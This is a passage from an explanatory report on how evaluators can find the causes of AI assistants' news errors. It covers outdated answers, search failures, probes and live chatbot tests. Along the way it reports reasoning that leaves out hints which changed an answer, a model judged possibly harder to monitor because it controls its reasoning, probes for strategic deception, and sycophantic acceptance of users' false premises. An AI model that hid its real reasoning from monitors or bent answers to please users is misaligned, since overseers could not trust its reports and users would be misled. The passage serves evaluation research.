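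The model's reasoning is much less informative when it doesn't mention the user's remark. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%. One of the hints was a professor's supposed opinion, which is similar to the user remarks that might lead an assistant to tailor its answer.

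Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the user's remark caused an error. If reasoning mentions such a cause 25% of the time when it is real, and never otherwise, then finding no mention lowers the chance only to

0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 43%.

With DeepSeek-R1's rate, the result would be 38%. These rates come from older models, and newer ones may mention more or less. One reason for caution is that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1 describes the model as among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling the content of its extended reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

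The model may mention the user's opinion in its reasoning and still give the answer it would have given anyway, so the evaluator should remove the user's remark and see whether the answer changes. Outsiders may not see the mention at all, because some companies hide the reasoning or show only a summary, which can leave it out.

### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A model's ability to produce the right answer is weak evidence that it had a motive for giving a wrong one, because models often get questions they can answer wrong for other reasons. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, first asked three open-weight models each question six times. If all six answers were right, they counted the model as knowing the fact. If none were right, they counted it as ignorant. They set aside questions with a mix of right and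 wrong answers.

They then put the known questions into new prompts and counted the errors. The mildest prompt asked only for answers that were "entirely factual and precise" and included one worked example. The models still got 4% to 12% of the known questions wrong. Mistral 7B, for instance, had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but under this prompt it answered that the trench was in the Pacific. When the prompt began with several false answers to other questions, the error rate rose to between 11% and 24%.

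No user had expressed a view about the Java Trench. An evaluator has to judge tailored errors against this kind of background error rate, which a harmless change of wording can estimate better than a plain rerun. If adding a sentence about the weather turns 8% of right answers wrong and adding one about Francis turns 10% wrong, the content of the sentence about Francis accounts for little of its effect.

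Whether a model lacks the right answer or knows it and still gets the question wrong affects how well repairs work. Adding an instruction to be factual corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on known questions, but at most about 3% of those on unknown ones. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a later study, tested the same distinction by *steering*, which means changing a model's intermediate numbers to push it towards correct answers. Steering should help only if the model has the knowledge. It reduced errors on known facts by up to 22%, compared with less than 8% on unknown ones.

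The models also gave some wrong answers with high certainty even though they held the right ones, so a confident tone doesn't show that a model lacked the right answer. Simhi and colleagues call all errors despite knowledge "dishonest", in quotation marks, because the answer conflicts with the model's internal knowledge. By that definition, Mistral's answer about the Java Trench was "dishonest", whatever caused the conflict.

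Larger models store more facts, so finding the right answer in one is even less remarkable. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it given the text that preceded it in the article. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions, two of which gave the answer and asked for the subject. The model had to answer each question correctly in more than half of the eight attempts they could grade.

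GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without extended reasoning they couldn't reliably recall 25% to 33%. With reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. Finding that a model had stored the right answer therefore isn't enough to show that it tailored a wrong answer to the user, because models store many facts that they would get wrong no matter who asked.

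Calderon and colleagues chose facts that don't change. To adapt their test to a change of officeholder, an evaluator could take an article written after the change and cut it off just before the new officeholder's name. The surrounding text might make the name easy to guess. It might also supply the date that the original question lacked, in which case a correct completion would show only that the model can answer when it knows which period is meant.

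### Answers that a model ranks first but doesn't give

The methods so far judge a model by what it writes. A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some property of an answer, such as whether it is correct, from the numbers the model computes internally.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used probes to look for knowledge that never reaches the output. For each of about 1,700 questions, they collected 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then formed every pair of one right and one wrong answer and calculated

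K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs.

They calculated K once with scores based on the probabilities the model assigns to words, and once with a probe's scores. On average across three models with seven to nine billion parameters, K was 40% higher, in relative terms, with the probe. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

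One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, so the answer is Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The model's output probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of them, while the probe ranked it higher in all eight.

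The right answer could be recovered from the model, but it gave a different one even though there was no user to please, probably because text about the engine had tied "B58" strongly to BMW. An outdated fact has the same advantage over its replacement. For example, twelve years of articles tie "pope" to Francis. Walters and colleagues may have seen a similar effect when the old club overtook the new one in a model's last layers.

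Outdated facts are also difficult for probes. Gekhman and colleagues trained theirs to separate right answers from wrong ones, using facts such as authors and manufacturers. "Francis" was the right answer to "Who is the pope?" for twelve years. A probe might still score it highly because the model learned it as true, and fail to detect that it is outdated. Anyone using such a probe on recent facts should first test it on pairs of former and current answers.

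### Probes for deception and sycophancy

Other probes are designed to detect deception directly. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B and set its threshold so that it falsely flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies. At that threshold, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies in their tests.

Even with those rates, many of the probe's alarms would be false if deception is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are deceptive. The probe would flag 95 of them and 99 honest answers, so about half of its alarms would be false. If the false-alarm rate rose to 5% on questions about the news, the probe would flag 495 honest answers, and only 16% of the flagged answers would be deceptive.

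Such a rise is plausible because a probe often does worse on material unlike its training data. Simhi and colleagues trained probes to separate errors on known facts from correct answers. The probes' accuracy on a different style of prompt was about five points lower on average at one of the middle layers. Probes trained on a general collection of right and wrong answers, rather than on the particular model's errors, did worse throughout.

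Measuring the false-alarm rate on tailored errors requires correctly labelled examples. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers lack replies they can confidently call deceptive or honest, and the problem is worse for sycophancy. An experimenter will usually label an answer sycophantic if the model switched to the user's false claim. A probe trained on such labels learns to detect the switch, so its alarm can't show whether the model was trying to please the user or took the claim as evidence.

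Probes may still separate some kinds of agreement. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found different internal directions for agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one and praising the user. They could strengthen or weaken each direction without much effect on the others. No published study appears to report false-alarm rates for a sycophancy probe on recent facts with search results in the prompt. Until one does, an alarm is a reason to run the comparisons with and without the user but can't replace them.

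Experiments that change a model's internals and observe the result, such as the weight pruning by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, give better evidence of causes than probes do, because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses.

### Which year the model takes as the present

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, August 2026) shows that a model can hold two answers to a simple question at once. The study asked models for the current year directly and also had them continue phrases such as "In 1960 there". A model that continues with "was" treats 1960 as past, while one that continues with "is" or "will" treats it as present or future. The model's implied current year is the first year for which the present and future forms together are more likely than the past forms.

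In 13 models that had not yet been trained as assistants, the implied year was within about ten months of the training cutoff on average. Van Adrichem and colleagues then tried to change it by stating a different year in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. A small model trained with such prompts correctly repeated the stated year for 94.6% of 351 target years, but its verb tenses matched that year for only 1.7%.

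Some larger models from other families did better on tense, but none did well. Qwen3.5 27B and Qwen3.5 9B both repeated the stated year every time, but their tenses matched in only 53% and about 1% of cases, respectively. No other model reached 40% on tense. Editing the weights could change either year, but not both together.

The internal mechanisms also differed. In one model, the researchers took the internal state at the year in the prompt and replaced one dimension with its value from a prompt about another year. The predicted tense changed to fit the other year, so the model uses this information to choose a tense. The researchers found no comparably consistent mechanism for the year that models state when asked.

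Assistants often receive today's date in their instructions, and so did the models in some of the search experiments. If commercial assistants behave like these models, an assistant can state the date correctly and still treat the end of its training data as the present in other respects. That could help explain why it calls Francis "the current pope" after being told it is June 2025, even without any influence from the user. The link is a guess, because the study measured verb tense, not answers about officeholders. Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried to infer the year from factual questions but got no clear result.

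The study also shows a weakness in MASK's consistency checks. A model that gives the same year three times would pass the repetition test even if its verb tenses implied a different year. Related questions would catch this conflict only if they tested the fact in a sufficiently different way.

### Two answers with different strengths

Since a recoverable right answer doesn't prove a motive, it helps to ask how firmly the model held it. Let p be the share of runs with the right answer when the model sees the saved pages without the user's remark, and q the share with the remark. The remark has shifted the odds by a factor of

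[p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)].

Two invented cases each have 20 runs per condition. In the first, the model answers "Leo" in 12 neutral runs and in 6 runs with the remark, so the odds of that answer fall by a factor of 3.5. A rational reader might well give a stranger's confident claim that much weight. In the second, the count falls from 19 to 3, and the odds fall by a factor of about 108. That drop would be justified only if users made such claims about a hundred times as often when they were true as when they were false, which is hard to believe of an unsupported remark about the pope.

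Both models had the right answer and both moved away from it, but only the second moved further than the evidence could plausibly justify. Twenty runs are too few to be sure of this. The 95% intervals are about 0.9 to 13 in the first case and 10 to more than 1,000 in the second, so they overlap slightly. The calculation also assumes that the frequency of an answer equals the model's confidence in it, but the B58 example shows that a model's output can be a poor guide to what it has stored.

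Even a factor of 100 wouldn't show that the model was seeking the user's approval unless the evaluator also repeated the test with a stranger's claim or a hidden answer. Nor does the absence of a lie rule out approval-seeking. A model that hasn't learned who the new minister is can still seek approval by guessing the name the user hopes for when it should answer "I don't know". MASK would record "no belief" in this case, and therefore no lie.

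### What an outsider can test

Someone with only a chat window can ask the neutral question in a fresh conversation with memory turned off, and repeat it, but they can't make the product return the same search results. Pasting the pages into the message comes close, but the evidence then comes from the user, and a model that gives less weight to user messages than to tool results may treat it differently.

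Access through an API solves this problem, since a developer can define a search tool that returns saved text. MASK, the tests by Calderon and colleagues and the comparison of odds can all be run through an API, without the model's weights. The MASK replication covered seven newer models during a five-week project, using a free implementation from the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation library. A developer can see only as much of the model's stated reasoning as the company releases.

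Probes, steering and weight editing require access to a model's weights, so outsiders can use them only on open-weight models. Results from an open model are weak evidence about a commercial one. Simhi and colleagues compared three models in pairs, on questions that both models in a pair could answer but sometimes got wrong. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, both got 10% to 36% wrong. A probe that explains why Llama named the wrong pope may therefore be little help in explaining why ChatGPT did.

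## What outside tests of live assistants show

Evidence about commercial assistants comes mainly from academics and journalists who put questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and their rivals and grade the answers. They see little of how an assistant produces an answer, so they can count errors more reliably than they can explain them.

### Same-day news in six languages

For two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues tested six models on stories the BBC had published the same day (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). Each day, Gemini 3 Flash, one of the six, wrote 25 multiple-choice questions from each of six BBC services, making 2,100 in all. One question asked why NASA had cut short its first launch rehearsal for the Artemis II mission, and the answer was a hydrogen leak. The models, all of which now have successors, used their own companies' search tools.

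The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column is calculated from the overall percentages.

| Model | All questions | US and Canada | Hindi | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6 | 96.6 | 90.0 | 92 |
| Grok 4 | 95.0 | 96.9 | 86.0 | 105 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 | 96.0 | 88.0 | 132 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4 | 95.7 | 82.0 | 202 |
| GPT-5 | 85.0 | 88.6 | 75.4 | 315 |
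| GPT-4o mini | 69.0 | 74.3 | 54.6 | 651 |

With search off, accuracy on the US and Canadian questions fell to between 51% and 61%. That is still high for same-day news, but random guessing among five options would be right 20% of the time, and some questions concerned older background facts. Without search, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 31 percentage points and Grok 4's by 46. These drops show how much the correct answers depended on search, but not that retrieval caused the errors that remained with search on.

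The answer options also helped the assistants. On one day in April 2026, Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions with and without them. Without the options, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%, so the share of wrong answers more than doubled. Accuracy fell by 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 22 for GPT-4o mini. Some of the drop came from abstentions, because the graders marked replies such as "I could not find" as wrong.

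### What the AI judges blamed

Three AI models then sorted all 1,497 wrong answers from the February test by cause.

| Assigned cause | Errors | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Found nothing relevant, or too little | 581 | 38.8 |
| Used a related source with different details | 490 | 32.7 |
| Had the right information but gave a malformed answer | 137 | 9.2 |
| Overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs | 123 | 8.2 |
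| Attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 67 | 4.5 |
| Misread the right source | 49 | 3.3 |
| Confused dates or gave outdated information | 27 | 1.8 |
| Dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 23 | 1.5 |

Suzgun and colleagues count the first two rows as retrieval problems, and so attribute 71.5% of errors to retrieval. They conclude that models almost always extract the right answer once they have the right source.

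The judges often disagreed about the cause. All three chose the same one for 54.5% of errors, and two of the three agreed on another 36.1%. For the remaining 141 errors, each judge chose a different cause, so a fixed order of priority determined the label. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.54, assuming each judge used the categories about as often as they appear in the final labels. It was 0.915 when AI judges only had to mark the free answers right or wrong.

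Even if the priority order had wrongly put all 141 disputed errors in the first two rows, those rows would still hold 62% of the total without them, and retrieval would remain the largest cause. A mistake shared by all three judges would be a bigger problem. The judges labelled finished answers, and nobody reran the questions to test the labels. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that labels assigned by reading a completed record can't separate a cause of failure from something that accompanies it. For example, a model might miss the BBC article, find the right figure elsewhere and then choose a different one, in which case the missing article wouldn't explain the error. Suzgun and colleagues call their counts approximate and plan to compare a sample with human labels.

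The categories also make two causes hard to measure. No row covers errors made without searching, so any such errors are probably counted under "found nothing relevant". There is a row for outdated information, but most questions were about details of new events, which had no earlier answer for a model to repeat. The 1.8% in that row is therefore weak evidence of how often assistants give outdated answers after a new person takes office.

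The second row may also include some outdated answers. When asked how many people the authorities had evacuated from the Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir during floods, GPT-5 answered 50,000 and cited two news reports with that figure. BBC Arabic gave about 180,000. The lower number may well be an earlier count, which would make the answer outdated as well as badly sourced.

### Why another study blames the use of evidence

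Hu and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion. In their reruns, most failures of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro involved misread evidence or distracting pages.

The conflict is partly due to the questions. A model can easily report a detail from a single news article if it has the article, but may struggle to find that detail otherwise. Many of the models probably didn't have the article, because the BBC restricts AI companies' access to its site. GPT-5, GPT-4o mini and Claude almost never cited the BBC, so they had to find the same details elsewhere. Hu and colleagues took many of their questions from SealQA, which is designed so that search results conflict or don't help, so the results were likely to distract the models.

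The systems differed too. GPT-4o mini produced 43% of the errors that the judges sorted and GPT-5 another 21%, so the overall percentages mostly describe two older OpenAI models. The difference in systems can't explain everything, because even if every GPT-4o mini error came from retrieval, retrieval would still account for about half of the other models' errors. Gemini 3 Pro fits Hu and colleagues' account somewhat better than the rest, because the judges attributed 21% of its errors to overriding the evidence, compared with 6% to 10% for the other models.

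The labelling rules probably matter most. Suzgun and colleagues give each error one label, while TREKTrace allows several and counts a search as successful if the decisive fact came back at all. Three of the errors that Suzgun and colleagues publish as examples of "retrieval and grounding failures" would probably pass that test:

- Asked for the budget per episode of the television series *Heated Rivalry*, Claude found two sources that put it below 5 million Canadian dollars, which matched the expected answer. It chose 3.6 million from a third source.
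- Asked about US tariff revenue, Gemini 3 Pro found the expected figure of $240 billion but preferred $320 billion.
- Asked how much land a freed captive in Florida received in 1813, Grok mentioned a grant of five acres, which equals the expected 2.02 hectares. It answered with a further grant of 350 acres.

Nobody knows how many of the 490 errors in the second row are like these. If none are, retrieval accounts for 72% of all errors and poor use of evidence for 19%. If all are, retrieval falls to 39% and poor use of evidence rises to 52%. The main result therefore depends heavily on how the judges treated this one category.

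Every question came from a known BBC article, so reruns like TREKTrace's could narrow this range. For now, both studies may be right about their own material. A local news service has good reason to improve its index first, while a service that handles widely reported but disputed facts may gain more from training its model to choose between sources.

### The Hindi gap

All six models scored lowest on the Hindi questions, averaging 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five services. Excluding GPT-4o mini, the error rate was about 16% in Hindi and 5% to 8% elsewhere, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers.

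The models' weakness in Hindi seems to arise when they search, since the results with search off suggest that their grasp of the language wasn't the main problem. Without search, GPT-5 answered about 60% of the Hindi questions correctly, slightly more than its score on the US and Canadian questions. Search added only 15 points in Hindi, half of what it added for the US and Canada.

Suzgun and colleagues suspect that searches for Hindi questions often lead to English pages with different details. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for these questions, though with only 3% of the citations. In one case, BBC Hindi reported that 7% of the world's merchant sailors were Indian. GPT-5 answered 10%, citing an English-language industry site. Other English sources give 10% to 12%, so the model may have accurately reported a competing estimate.

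All the queries came from servers in the US, which may have favoured English pages. BBC Hindi also ran more local, transport and education stories, and models did worse on those subjects in every language. When Suzgun and colleagues compared only the education questions, the models still did worse in Hindi.

A person's language, like their location, can affect which pages an assistant finds. The BBC services asked about different stories, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of language. That requires asking for the same fact in each language. *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones*, from the trade site Search Engine World, reports that ChatGPT gave the current German tax rate on restaurant meals (7%) when asked in German and the old rate (19%) when asked in English. One pair of answers could differ by chance, but repeating the question many times in each language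 would show whether language made the difference.

### False premises and the charge of sycophancy

In another test, Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in each of 100 questions about US and Canadian news. In one question, they wrote that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name, but it was his father who had died. A sixth option let the model answer "none of the above" or say that it had too little information. The table gives the results for four models, in percent.

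| Model | Flagged the false premise | Chose the right option |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 36 | 19 |

These models had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from the same days. Noticing the problem and answering correctly were partly separate skills. Grok chose the right option at least 11 times without flagging the premise, and Claude flagged at least 32 premises in questions it then got wrong.

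Suzgun and colleagues describe this as sycophancy at the level of retrieval. In their account, a model treats the user's version of events as true, searches for material that fits it and builds an answer from what it finds. The experiment doesn't show that this happened, though it is possible.

The 64% acceptance rate for GPT-5 includes every premise that the model failed to flag. By that rule, Grok accepted 41% of the premises, including at least 11 where it still chose the right option. GPT-5's reply about Jackson may also have a more innocent explanation. It gave his birth name as Jesse Louis Jackson Jr., which is correct for the man named in the question, and cited pages about him. GPT-5 should have pointed out that he was alive, but the reply gives no sign that it was deferring to anyone.

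An evaluator would need the search queries to show that a false premise steered the search, but the published analysis relies on citations. Even a query that repeated the premise would be weak evidence of deference to the user, because assistants normally take most of their search terms from the conversation.

The large drop in accuracy may also reflect a tendency to avoid the sixth option, which declined to answer. That option was apparently the right choice, so a model that avoided it would score badly even when it detected a problem with the premise. Claude's 32 or more errors after a warning are consistent with it. An evaluator could test this explanation by adding the sixth option to ordinary questions and including some true-premise questions for which that option is the right choice.

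The most important omission is a matched condition in which the model answers from the same saved pages, but the false detail is attributed to a stranger or left out. Without this comparison, researchers can't tell whether the model is deferring to the user or just trusting what is in the prompt.

The test is still a warning that when people misremember the news, a confident answer may not correct them. It doesn't show how often this happens in normal use, where most questions have true premises.

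### What journalists found in the free versions

Suzgun and colleagues describe the models they tested as production systems, although they accessed them through APIs. The public broadcasters' 2025 study is older, but it tested the free, default versions that individual users see, according to Popular Information. The journalists who marked the answers received them anonymised.

According to the EBU, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages. Every broadcaster used the same 30 core questions, and some added questions about local issues. Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. DW, the German international broadcaster, reported that 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major factual errors. On DW's own questions, 53% of answers had a significant problem and 29% had a problem with accuracy.

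A correct answer without proper sources could count as having a significant problem, so the 45% isn't an error rate. This matters most for Gemini, whose high total reflects its sourcing much more than its factual accuracy. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 76% of Gemini's answers had significant problems, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Sourcing problems affected 72% of Gemini's answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

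A more recent test raises the same difficulty. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study in which 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained a factual error.

The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* divides the problems into 38 types. Eight concern accuracy:

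- invented facts
- misreported sources
- outdated information
- wrong chronology
- unsupported claims about causes
- overgeneralisation
- confused people, places or institutions
- faulty reasoning

The other 30 cover quotations, context, opinion presented as fact, editorialising, sourcing and the assistant's general conduct. One answer can have several.

These labels describe what is wrong with an answer, and the same fault can have different causes, as in the pope and NATO examples. The labels also overlap. In June 2025, Copilot told the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne that the astronauts stranded in space were expected back in February, although they had already returned. The answer was outdated, but the toolkit lists it under chronology, so a count of "outdated information" alone would miss it. The toolkit includes sycophancy in a category for oversensitivity to the wording of a question.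 Asking the core questions in the same form every time can't show how often sycophancy occurs.

### Asking the same question again

In February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models neutral questions about false claims just before publishing a fact check, and again afterwards. They found 39 major errors in the first five months.

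Between the two attempts, a fact check with the right answer was published online, while the models' training probably stayed the same. Every model that had mistaken a fake picture of a Ryanair window for a real one on the first attempt gave the right answer on the second. On other claims, Grok and one Gemini model cited the new fact check in their corrected answers. A lack of good evidence on the web is therefore a plausible cause of the first errors, and the models could evidently use such evidence once it existed.

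Persistent errors are harder to explain. Two Gemini models continued to label a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. They may not have searched, or they may have failed to find or use the fact check.

Repeating a question can also produce a new error. Grok first invented a quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. When asked again after the fact check appeared, it left out the quotation but said that he wasn't the mayor. That had been true until he took office in January 2026, so the first error looks like fabrication and the second like outdated knowledge.

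OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used APIs rather than their consumer products. Google also said the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the claims when the company tested them. But Google ran that test after Full Fact contacted it, when many of the fact checks were probably already online. Its better results could come from a better product, a newer model or the published fact checks.

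Full Fact has since started asking a fixed set of questions every day. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers ten weeks and 22 questions whose answers staff marked by hand. Many answers were accurate, but the models sometimes presented old policies or figures as current, or gave the rules of one UK nation as if they applied to all four, and one model failed to give a coherent answer.

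Asking the same question every day helps find the cause of an error because developers don't normally retrain a model overnight. If an answer is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, old training data can't be the whole explanation. The assistant may have searched on only one of the days, the search results may have changed, or the answer may have varied by chance. The company may also have changed the model's instructions or replaced the model without changing the product's name.

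The timing of the errors can help separate these possibilities. Suppose a question is asked daily for ten weeks and 14 of the 70 answers are wrong. If the errors are scattered across the ten weeks, the likely cause is chance or inconsistency in when the assistant searches. If they all fall in the first two weeks, something probably changed on day 15, such as a new page in the search index or a system update. A new page should affect only related questions, while a system update may change unrelated answers on the same day.

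Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* says the charity will publish its results in full and check whether answers stay the same when the wording changes. This would show whether the user's beliefs affect the answers only if some versions stated those beliefs. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, comes closer to testing this in its recurring chatbot audit, which includes leading questions and prompts written as if by bad actors. But these prompts can change the request as well as the apparent user, so a different answer may not be due to tailoring. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that anyone repeating the audit weeks later will probably get different results.

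### The denial of Maduro's capture

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A few hours later, the magazine WIRED asked several AI assistants about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied it and suggested that the user might have seen misinformation.

WIRED called such answers expected behaviour, because models know nothing after their training cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When its researchers asked ChatGPT WIRED's question again on 5 January, ChatGPT searched and answered correctly. They inferred that it was inconsistent about when to search. Perplexity told WIRED that its own error occurred because the query had been flagged as "likely fraud".

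| Evidence | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2024 | Knowledge of the capture from training | Why search didn't supply the news |
| Both assistants contradicted the user | Factual sycophancy | Causes unrelated to pleasing the user |
| Maduro had been free until that day | Fabrication of the claim that he was free | Whether the claim came from stored knowledge or old pages |
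| ChatGPT searched and answered correctly two days later | The cutoff as a sufficient cause on its own | Whether ChatGPT had searched the first time |
| Perplexity reported a fraud flag | If true, an explanation based only on the model's own judgement | Whether Perplexity searched, and why ChatGPT failed |

In the second row, the user's premise was true, so an assistant that simply agreed would have been right. Training models to challenge premises more often could make this kind of error more common.

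ChatGPT's error required both the training cutoff and the lack of usable search results. The Tow Center's retest shows that the old training data alone didn't make the error inevitable, which is a good reason to reject WIRED's account as a full explanation.

The retest is weaker evidence that ChatGPT hadn't searched on 3 January. By 5 January, two more days of reports were online. A search on 3 January might have returned mostly old pages, or the model might have retrieved the news but treated it as implausible. The second answer could also have been right by chance. A missing search is still the simplest explanation, but confirming it would require a record of the first run. Repeating the question many times within the same hour would at least have shown how much the answers varied while the available news stayed about the same.

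Perplexity's explanation is more specific, but it rests on a spokesperson's statement. CJR interprets the statement to mean that the system used less computing power on the query, so the answer may have relied on old data. A search may still have run. Perplexity's answer described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", while the latest training cutoff that Suzgun and colleagues list for any model is August 2025. The phrase could come from retrieved pages, a model with newer training data, or a guess about the date.

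### What outsiders can't see

People outside Perplexity know about the fraud flag only because the company's statement revealed it. AI companies don't disclose how they decide which queries to search, and CJR notes that the process probably changes constantly. Full Fact couldn't tell which model versions people were using in the consumer apps.

Even the sources behind an answer can be hard to identify. Gemini's API returned its citations as redirect links, which Suzgun and colleagues couldn't trace automatically to the underlying pages.

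Outside testers also can't see all the instructions that companies give their models. Of the four companies whose models Suzgun and colleagues tested, only xAI and Anthropic publish theirs. xAI tells Grok that its knowledge is continuously updated, with no strict cutoff. Anthropic gives Claude a cutoff date and tells it to warn users that it may not know about later events. These differences could affect how a model responds to surprising news, but the effect is hard to measure because the companies' search tools and training also differ.

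To let outsiders trace a wrong answer to its cause, a provider would have to release at least four kinds of record for that answer:

- **The system:** the exact model version, its instructions and the date it received. These would show whether two answers came from the same set-up.
- **The route:** whether search was available, whether it ran or failed, and any flag or usage limit that affected the decision. These would separate a model's misjudgement from a restriction imposed elsewhere in the system.
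- **The evidence:** every query, the full list of results and the text that reached the model, including anything a filter removed. These would separate retrieval failures from evidence-use failures.
- **The user information:** any memories, location or earlier messages that the system used, and whether they entered the search, the writing or both.

Publishing all this would expose private conversations and could help fraudsters avoid detection. A provider could instead give users the records of their own answers and let independent auditors inspect a wider sample under confidentiality rules.

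Auditors would also need a way to rerun a saved case with one thing changed, because records alone can't show whether a user's remark affected the answer. In the Maduro case, though, a single entry showing whether ChatGPT had searched on 3 January would have been enough to confirm or refute the Tow Center's explanation.
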